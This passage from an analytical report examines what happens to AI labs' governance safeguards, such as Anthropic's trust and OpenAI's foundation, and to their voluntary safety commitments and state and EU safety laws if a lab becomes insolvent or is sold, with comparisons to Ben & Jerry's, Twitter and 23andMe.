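Nobody has tested how this works in a public benefit corporation. Creditors probably could not sue over the balancing duty, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can enforce it. Creditors could still accuse directors of dishonesty or of enriching themselves. Shareholders in an insolvent company have little money left to protect and little reason to pay for a lawsuit, so the duty to the public might go unenforced.

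Before filing for bankruptcy, directors could look for a buyer with a good safety record, or transfer testing tools to an outside group for fair value. They could not give away valuable assets, because creditors can ask a court to reverse transfers that an insolvent company made for too little in return.

Lenders may also act before any bankruptcy. Since 2023, Delaware law has let a board transfer mortgaged assets to a lender without a shareholder vote if the assets are worth no more than the debt and the charter doesn't require a vote. The founders' 50.1% would not help them stop such a transfer.

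### Sales and reorganisations in bankruptcy court

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its assets, including the whole business, with a judge's approval. The company usually finds an initial bidder and then holds an auction. The judge considers whether the company has a sound business reason for the sale and has run a fair process. Shareholders generally don't vote, so Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation would lose their usual power to block a sale, though they could object in court.

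The buyer in a bankruptcy sale can usually take the assets free of the old company's debts, which makes this kind of sale attractive. The sale can also happen quickly. A judge approved the sale of Lehman Brothers' North American brokerage business to Barclays within a week of Lehman's filing in September 2008. An AI lab could argue for similar speed because its researchers might leave during a long auction.

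A bankrupt company can instead reorganise and continue under new owners. Creditors vote on a plan that sets what each group will receive, and they often accept shares in place of the money they are owed. If shareholders receive nothing, the plan can cancel their shares without their agreement. Delaware law then lets the company amend its charter to carry out the plan without another vote by directors or shareholders. The plan could therefore remove the trust's special share and the company's public benefit status.

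The trust could not easily keep its share by arguing that it has no claim on profits. Shareholders generally cannot keep anything in a reorganisation if a group of unsecured creditors is not paid in full and votes against the plan. In 1988, in a case about a Minnesota farm, the US Supreme Court held that an ownership interest is still property when the business owes more than it is worth. The court relied on an older decision that also treated an interest giving only control as property.

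The Bankruptcy Code also requires a reorganised company's charter to prohibit non-voting shares. If Amazon and Google exchanged unpaid computing bills for shares in a reorganised Anthropic, those shares would have to carry votes. This could give the two suppliers influence they lack under Anthropic's present charter, which gives their Class N shares no vote.

When FTX went bankrupt, its administrators could sell its stake in Anthropic but could not rewrite Anthropic's charter, because FTX was only a shareholder.

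### A worked insolvency

The figures in this example are invented. A lab has the same share structure as Anthropic and assets worth $60 billion as a working business. It owes $30 billion to lenders with a claim on those assets and $70 billion to suppliers and bondholders without one. Its debts exceed its assets by $40 billion.

A buyer could pay $1 billion for all the ordinary shares, but the lab would still owe $100 billion. Paying those debts would bring the total cost to $101 billion for assets worth $60 billion. The purchase makes sense only if creditors accept much less than they are owed.

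Suppose the unsecured creditors agree to take $27 billion in place of the $70 billion they are owed. The buyer would now spend $58 billion, including the price of the shares, and gain $2 billion. But one supplier owed $5 billion could refuse. Its share of the settlement would have been $1.9 billion, so paying it in full would cost the buyer another $3.1 billion and turn the gain into a $1.1 billion loss.

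In a court-approved asset sale, the buyer could pay $58 billion without taking on the lab's debts. The secured lenders would receive their $30 billion, and the unsecured creditors would share $28 billion. In a reorganisation, the lab would still owe the $30 billion of secured debt, and the unsecured creditors would receive new shares worth the remaining $30 billion. Legal costs would reduce both amounts.

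| Route | Unsecured creditors receive | What happens to the trust's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share purchase with a debt settlement | 39 cents per dollar | Survives; the trust still elects four of seven directors |
| Asset sale | 40 cents per dollar | Survives, but in a company that no longer owns the models |
| Reorganisation | 43 cents per dollar, in shares | The plan cancels it unless creditors agree to keep it |

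In a share purchase, the buyer might refuse to proceed unless the founders and the trust first gave up their special shares. The trust would then have to choose between losing its power immediately and risking a bankruptcy in which it might lose that power anyway.

A reorganisation could preserve the trust if creditors wanted it. Some might think safety commitments make the lab more valuable to customers or less likely to face lawsuits. A group of creditors accepts a plan if more than half of those voting agree and those in favour hold at least two-thirds of the debt owed to all who vote. In this case, if the creditors owed the full $70 billion all voted, a cloud supplier owed $25 billion could block acceptance by itself. The supplier would then have strong grounds to stop the trust from keeping its old share.

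Creditors might also disagree about who should buy the lab. Suppose a company with a good safety record offered $57 billion in the asset sale, $1 billion less than its competitor. If the lower bid won, unsecured creditors would recover 1.4 cents less for each dollar they were owed. A judge can accept a lower bid if it is better in other ways, such as being more likely to close. It is an open question whether a public benefit corporation could use its mission to justify the loss, and creditors would probably object.

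### Property that belongs to a non-profit

Bankruptcy law gives non-profits some protection that companies do not have. Creditors cannot force a non-profit into bankruptcy. A non-profit that files voluntarily must still follow state laws that restrict how charities transfer property. A state attorney general can therefore object if a bankrupt non-profit testing group tries to sell donated research tools to a company that would use them for another purpose.

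These rules would protect the OpenAI Foundation's own property but not OpenAI's models, which belong to the business. The Foundation's stake could also become worthless if the business failed. The attorneys general could go to court to enforce the promises OpenAI made in 2025, since bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its regulations. But a company that bought the models would not have made those promises.

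Charity law would not protect Anthropic's trust, because the trust is non-charitable. Its power comes from Anthropic's charter and an unpublished trust agreement.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is the only company Fried and Reiter know of that had guardians of this kind before OpenAI and Anthropic. It is also the only one of the three whose guardians have had to deal with a corporate owner.

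By 1999 Ben & Jerry's share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the business in 2000 and agreed to let independent directors protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand. These directors held nine of the 11 board seats and chose their own successors. Unilever could not remove them, but it chose the chief executive and controlled finances and daily operations.

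For two decades Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors kept their disagreements private, and the directors sometimes got their way. They say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. A seller whose share price has fallen can therefore still obtain lasting protection for its mission. But Ben & Jerry's was not bankrupt, and its founders still controlled it when Unilever made its offer.

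In July 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli manufacturer because they wanted to end sales in Israeli-controlled territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, including a New York fund that held $111 million of its shares. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. This is a poor measure of what the boycott cost, because Unilever also published disappointing results around that time.

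In June 2022, after the directors had tried to stop sales of the ice cream in Israel and the territories, Unilever gave the Israeli manufacturer the permanent right to sell it there. The directors sued Unilever, which settled in December, but the two sides soon disagreed about the settlement and went back to court.

Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. That December, Ben & Jerry's removed Anuradha Mittal, who chaired its independent directors, and set term limits for directors. Most of the independent directors have since left.

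Fried and Reiter conclude from this history that guardians can harm investors and defeat their own purpose. They argue that OpenAI's directors did both in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman but most of them ended up leaving instead. Fried told Gioino that "overall safety has been harmed by the guardians' attempt to increase safety." That is hard to establish, since nobody knows what Altman would have done if the directors had not dismissed him.

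Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The paper also covers only three companies, one of which has had no comparable crisis, so it is stronger evidence that guardians can fail badly than that they usually do.

Unilever's control of Ben & Jerry's daily operations may be the most relevant part of the case for an AI lab. Unilever could not remove the independent directors, but it could sell the Israeli business without their consent. The owner of an acquired lab could similarly leave a safety board in place but move the next model to another subsidiary, where the board might have no power to block its release.

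### Can investors end Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic's shareholders can change or end the trust without the trustees' agreement if a large enough majority votes for it. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and consider it a sensible protection for investors. They expect it to make the trustees more cautious, because directors who go too far could lose their seats. The company has not said how large the majority must be, though its advisers have said the requirement rises over time.

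*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by AI Lab Watch, quotes a clause from an earlier version of the company's charter. Changing certain rights required either 85% of the general votes or separate approval by different groups of shareholders, including holders of 50% of the Series A preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. AI Lab Watch wasn't sure whether this was the supermajority Anthropic had described or whether the unpublished trust agreement set a different one.

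In May 2026, Fried and Reiter noted that the founders' own shares might make it hard for other investors to end the trust. They expected this obstacle to shrink as Anthropic issued more shares. The October filing changed that by giving the founders a fixed 50.1% of the general votes.

The seven founders also own ordinary shares, which would give each of them another 1.6% of the total votes after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, they would have about 61% (50.1 + 7 × 1.6 = 61.3). If the rule still counts general votes, outside investors cannot reach a supermajority without the founders.

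The founders could probably block an 85% vote even if their special share didn't count. Each would hold about 3.2% of the Class A stock. Together they would hold about 22%, leaving other shareholders with 78%. These figures include some options and unvested shares, so the founders could have somewhat fewer votes.

thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Gioino's headline, written before the filing, described a mission that Wall Street could veto. That now looks misleading, because the people best placed to remove the trust work at Anthropic. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. This criticism still applies, but the stockholders who matter most are now the founders and staff.

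Given their pledges to charity, the founders may care less about profit than outside investors do. But even people who care about the mission could decide to end the trust in a crisis. If a buyer offered to save the lab only on that condition, the founders might believe that accepting would do more good than letting the company fail.

### The case for guardians

Directors who answer only to shareholders have little reason to refuse profitable work that endangers other people. Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its directors need other incentives when their decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company's advisers similarly present the trust as a way to commit Anthropic to safety while still earning profits for investors. Both accounts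 come from people who helped create the trust, so they are better evidence of its purpose than of its results.

Guardians may also do useful work that outsiders never see. Directors who persuade an owner to keep a factory open, or a lab to delay a dangerous model, may attract less attention than directors who start a public fight. A study of public crises therefore tends to make guardians look worse than they are.

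The way Ben & Jerry's directors used their mandate may have caused some of the trouble there. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott did not fit the company's historical mission, which centred on farming, the environment, charity and similar subjects. An oversight body with a narrower job, such as checking whether a model has passed agreed tests, would be less likely to make this mistake. OpenAI's safety committee is closer to this than Anthropic's trust is, because the trust must consider profits, the public and the company's mission together.

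Fried and Reiter accept that investors probably would not remove Anthropic's guardians if humanity were clearly in danger, because they might agree with the guardians or fear public anger and government intervention. The difficult cases are when the danger is uncertain but the harm from delay is obvious. A lab short of money would face more of these cases, since even a brief delay could make it miss a payment.

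Few other labs seem likely to copy these arrangements. Gioino reports that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati appointed guardians at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. If either company had to sell, no separate body would have the job of protecting its stated purpose during the negotiations.

At Anthropic and OpenAI, guardians would have the most influence while the company could still pay its bills. In the earlier illustration, where Anthropic's revenue halved, its money lasted until mid-2029. Before then, the trust's directors could refuse loans that would give a supplier control, or negotiate protection for safety staff with a possible buyer. They could also ask major lenders to agree in advance to support a reorganisation that kept the trust. Lenders would probably want a higher interest rate in return, and would have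 much less reason to agree after the company had missed a payment.

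## Safety frameworks and voluntary commitments after a sale

A lab's published safety promises would stay on its website after a forced sale, but the new owner could usually remove them. Most never legally bound the seller. State laws now require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but a company can still rewrite its framework.

### Why a published promise is rarely a contract

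A contract normally requires each side to give or promise something in exchange. A lab that posts a safety framework addresses it to everyone and asks for nothing in return, so a court would struggle to find a contract.

American courts have considered whether a company's published privacy policy is a contract. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, despite the privacy policy on its website. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' claims in 2004. It held that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read Northwest's policy.

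People who lose money by relying on a promise can sometimes enforce it without a contract. A business that signed a five-year deal because a lab promised outside testing might try this. Someone who fears the lab's next model would probably fail because they have lost nothing yet.

Even a court willing to enforce a framework might not be able to tell whether the company had broken it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would decide. A buyer could therefore decline to take those steps without clearly breaking the framework. However, the scores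 measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short policy could score badly.

### What passes to the buyer

In an asset purchase, the seller's liabilities normally stay behind. Under the rules on successor liability, American courts recognise four main exceptions:

- The buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, in words or by its conduct.
- The deal was a merger in all but name.
- The buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, usually with the same owners and managers.
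- The parties arranged the sale to cheat creditors.

In 1977, California's Supreme Court ruled on the case of a man who fell from a defective ladder. It held the company that had bought the ladder maker's business liable because that company had continued making the same line of ladders. Someone injured by an AI model released before a sale might use this argument against the buyer, though it is unsettled whether AI software counts as a product.

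Successor liability passes on only what the seller legally owed, so it does not turn a voluntary promise into a duty. Suppose a lab breaks a safety law in May, is fined $1 million, and is sold in June. A buyer of its shares would own a company that owed the fine, while a buyer of only its models would normally not owe it. Either buyer could adopt a weaker voluntary safety policy for the next model.

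A seller can get more protection by writing its promises into the purchase agreement, but somebody must be able to enforce them after the sale. Ben & Jerry's independent directors could sue Unilever, whereas DeepMind's founders would have had to sue their own employer.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions. The FTC can act even if there is no contract, but customers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves.

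A new owner that kept the lab's framework online while ignoring it would run a real risk under deception law. Openly withdrawing the framework would be much safer, because customers would then know that the promise had ended.

The FTC takes a stricter view when customers have already handed over their data. While Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, the FTC's head of consumer protection, Jessica Rich, warned both companies that WhatsApp's privacy promises would still apply. They would need users' consent before making material changes to how they used data they had already collected. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook. It gave existing users 30 days to opt out of Facebook using the information for advertising.

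A promise to test future models for dangers is harder to protect in this way, because users have not given the lab anything that depends on it. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to users when they chose a chatbot. Its case would be strongest if businesses had paid in advance for a model because of the lab's safety policy. Even then, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order, and the fine for breaking that order can exceed $50,000 per violation.

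### Promises to governments and competitors

In July 2023, seven developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The companies intended these commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A new owner could now argue that state laws have replaced them.

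Sixteen companies made more specific commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and define the level of risk they considered intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Inflection signed two months after Microsoft had hired nearly all its staff. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta signed too, so a likely buyer of a large lab would have made the same promise. However, each company sets its own limits.

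In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The charter is a statement of principles and not the legal document that governs the company.

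This clause would rarely require OpenAI to help a safety-focused competitor in trouble, because a lab about to run out of money is unlikely to be close to such a breakthrough. OpenAI would also decide whether the other project was safe enough to qualify, and the two would have to negotiate the details. A buyer of OpenAI could conclude that no project qualified. An agreement between two leading labs to stop competing might also break antitrust law.

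The most recent promise of this kind is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
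- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and oversees the controls

Of the measures in these voluntary agreements, the internal team comes closest to protecting a safety team's authority. The companies said they would adopt the measures whether or not they became law, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. But the accord isn't legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

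A sale between two of the six signatories would formally change little, since both have made the same promise. However, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, and their companies are among the most likely to rescue a lab in trouble.

### How Anthropic changed its policy without a sale

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, though no buyer had taken over the company. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

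Anthropic argued that stopping alone would do little good if competitors continued. A pause by the most careful lab could indeed leave less careful ones in front, and companies also need to revise their frameworks when they find better tests. But a lab in financial trouble would probably have no significant lead, so the new condition would excuse it from pausing just when it was under the most pressure to release a model.

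California already had a law requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it did not prevent the change. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company can therefore leave its most ambitious promises out of the document the state enforces.

Stelling and colleagues found other cases in which developers had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. They warn that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company records what it changed and gives its reasons.

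### Laws that apply whoever owns the lab

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, the most advanced and computing-intensive systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws together as a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country. The EU's AI Act also covers somewhat smaller models.

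| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Revenue needed for full duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
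| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Separate limit for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is one that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about following its framework.

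The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains nearly the same duties. In both states, a company can materially change its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Suppose a lab's framework promises four weeks of outside testing before every release. If a new owner buys the lab's shares on 1 March and releases a model on 10 March without the tests, the release would break the framework and could bring a fine. But if the owner removed the testing promise on 9 March, it could release the model the next day and wait until 8 April to publish the change. It would still have to disclose with the release how far outside evaluators had been involved, so the public would learn that the outside testing had not been done.

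California's fines would be a weak deterrent in any case. The maximum fine equals 72 minutes of lost income for the large buyer in the earlier example, which loses $20 million for each day of delay. Several violations would cost more, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Under the EU's law, by contrast, a company with €300 billion in yearly revenue could owe 3% of it, or €9 billion.

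### Do the state laws cover a buyer?

In a share purchase, the lab is still the developer, so its duties continue. They may grow, because the $500 million revenue threshold includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the lab, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A lab with $50 million in revenue that had trained a model above the computing threshold would not have to publish a framework unless a company with, for example, $100 billion in revenue bought it.

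Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. A lender that took control of a lab, as MPower's lenders did, might therefore bring the lab under the law. Conversely, an independent lab whose revenue fell below the threshold during a slump, to $400 million for example, would no longer be subject to the framework requirement the following year, when it might be most tempted to cut safety work.

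California's law is less clear about asset purchases. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and does not mention someone who buys a finished one. Google, Meta and OpenAI would almost certainly be covered already because of their own models, but they could apply their own frameworks to a model they bought and ignore the seller's.

California's definition of a developer matters more for a buyer that has never trained such a large model. Suppose a lab trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the buyer adapts it with another 10²⁵. The model is clearly large enough to qualify, because California counts both the original training and later changes. But the definition of a developer refers to the computing that the person has used or intends to use, and this buyer used only a thirtieth as much as the lab. A court could decide either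 way on whether the buyer is a developer. The buyer would have a stronger argument that the law doesn't cover it if it released the model unchanged.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered some buyers of AI models. Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reproduces an earlier text under which anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a model became its "large developer", provided the seller kept none of those rights. That clause would still have missed many licence-and-hire deals, because the start-up often keeps its technology. New York amended the law in March 2026, replacing a test based on computing with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) does not include the clause on buyers.

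New York will still require some information about new owners. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must file a statement with the state and renew it whenever ownership of a model changes. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone with a stake of at least 5%. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, and it can apply to any person who develops, releases or operates a large model without a current statement. The state could argue that this wording covers buyers, but a buyer could answer that lawmakers removed the clause that made this clear.

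Illinois adds a yearly outside audit. The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, so an AI developer that bought a testing firm could not use that firm for its audit. The auditor must assess whether senior staff responsible for safety have real power, which could reveal that they had lost authority after a takeover. But the audit would measure compliance with the framework in force at the time, so a buyer could weaken the framework first and still pass.

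California also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A buyer cutting half the workforce could find this easier to prove than one dismissing a single researcher. The law took effect more than three months after xAI dismissed Devin Kim.

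Only attorneys general can collect fines when a company breaks its safety framework. According to Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits, while California lets protected employees sue over retaliation. A safety researcher in California could therefore sue to get their job back, but not to make a new owner run a promised test. Steptoe also warns that Congress could override state AI laws, though the firm thought this unlikely at the time.

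### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

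A buyer that released new models under its own name would be a provider. If it bought an existing model and left it unchanged, responsibility would be less clear, because the seller developed the model and first put it on the market. A buyer would be unwise to rely on this uncertainty, since it would probably want to update the model.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

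If Meta bought a lab's models, it would not inherit the lab's signature on the EU code of practice, but it would still have to satisfy the AI Act in some other way. The code therefore protects safety work better than the White House or Seoul commitments do, because a company that leaves it is still bound by the Act.

### Twitter's voluntary code and its FTC order

Twitter left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk's takeover, and nobody could make it stay. But that August the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms, and some of its duties were similar to the code's commitments. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million under that law, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

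The company could not leave its FTC order in the same way. Twitter had accepted an order in 2011 after hackers gained control of accounts. In 2022 it paid $150 million for targeting ads with phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for security, and accepted a stricter order that required a privacy programme and regular outside assessments. The new order covered Twitter's successors, so it still applied after Musk merged Twitter into X Corp. In 2023 the company asked a federal court to end or change the order, and the court refused.

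The order also gave employees a reason to resist the new owner. In late 2022 Musk told staff to give outside writers full access to Twitter's internal systems. According to a 2024 letter from Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, long-serving security employees feared this would expose users' private information and violate the order, so they put safeguards in place instead.

An FTC order on AI testing could help safety staff after a takeover, because they could tell the new owner that skipping a test would be illegal. But the FTC normally obtains an order only after accusing a company of breaking the law, so a lab that has always kept its promises is the least likely to be under one when it is sold.

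### 23andMe's privacy promises in bankruptcy

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its most valuable asset was genetic data from about 15 million customers. Under its privacy policy, 23andMe could transfer the data in a sale, but the policy would still apply to the data afterwards.

Bankruptcy law gave 23andMe's privacy policy some force. A bankrupt company that has told customers it will not share their personal information can sell it only in line with that policy or after a review. An independent privacy ombudsman advises the judge in that review, and the judge must consider whether the sale would break other laws. 23andMe told bidders that they would have to follow its policy, and the FTC's chair urged that any buyer expressly agree to do so. More than two dozen states sued to stop the company from selling the data without customers' consent.

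The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million, but a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki won with $305 million. The non-profit agreed to set up a privacy advisory board, let customers delete their data and keep 23andMe's published privacy policy, which became part of the sale contract. The judge approved the sale in June 2025, although California still objected.

A bankrupt AI lab could try the same approach by requiring every bidder to keep certain tests or fund a safety team for five years. Because all bidders would face the same terms, the lab would not have to ask creditors to accept a lower bid from a safer buyer. Stelling and colleagues estimate that a framework combining the best commitments from all 12 companies would score 54%, three times the median, so a lab could copy stronger terms from other companies.

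However, the lab would have much less legal support than 23andMe, because the special bankruptcy rule covers only personal information and no equivalent rule provides for a safety ombudsman. Creditors could object that the terms had lowered every bid, and a judge might agree.

After 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, about 1.9 million customers asked it to delete their data, which reduced what a buyer would get. An AI lab's customers can stop paying, but they cannot withdraw a model's abilities. Safety promises are harder to define than promises about customer data, because they often concern models that do not exist yet. Terms tied to particular model weights, such as a ban on publishing them without outside tests, would be easier to enforce. The sale agreement would need to name someone, perhaps a state attorney general, who could go to court if the buyer broke the terms.

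### Who is bound by each document

A lab keeps its legal duties when someone buys its shares, so the third column concerns a company that buys its assets.

| Document | Binding on the seller | Binding on a buyer | Enforced by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary safety framework | No, but it must not deceive customers | No, unless the buyer adopts it | FTC, for deception |
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | No | Nobody directly |
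| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | No | Nobody directly |
| OpenAI's 2018 charter | No | No | Nobody directly |
| White House accord, 2026 | No | No | Nobody directly |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but used to show compliance with the AI Act | Only if the buyer signs | European Commission, through the AI Act |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, if it releases its own models; less clear for an unchanged model | European Commission |
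| California's SB 53 | Yes, including its own framework until it changes it | Yes, if it counts as a developer; it can use its own framework | State attorney general; employees for retaliation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | As in California, with a new ownership statement | State attorney general; financial services department for statements |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, with framework and audits from 2028 | Probably as in California | State attorney general |
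| Twitter's FTC order | Yes | Yes, if it counts as Twitter's successor | FTC and federal courts |
| 23andMe's privacy terms | Yes, through bankruptcy and consumer law | Yes, because the buyer agreed to them | Bankruptcy court, FTC and states |
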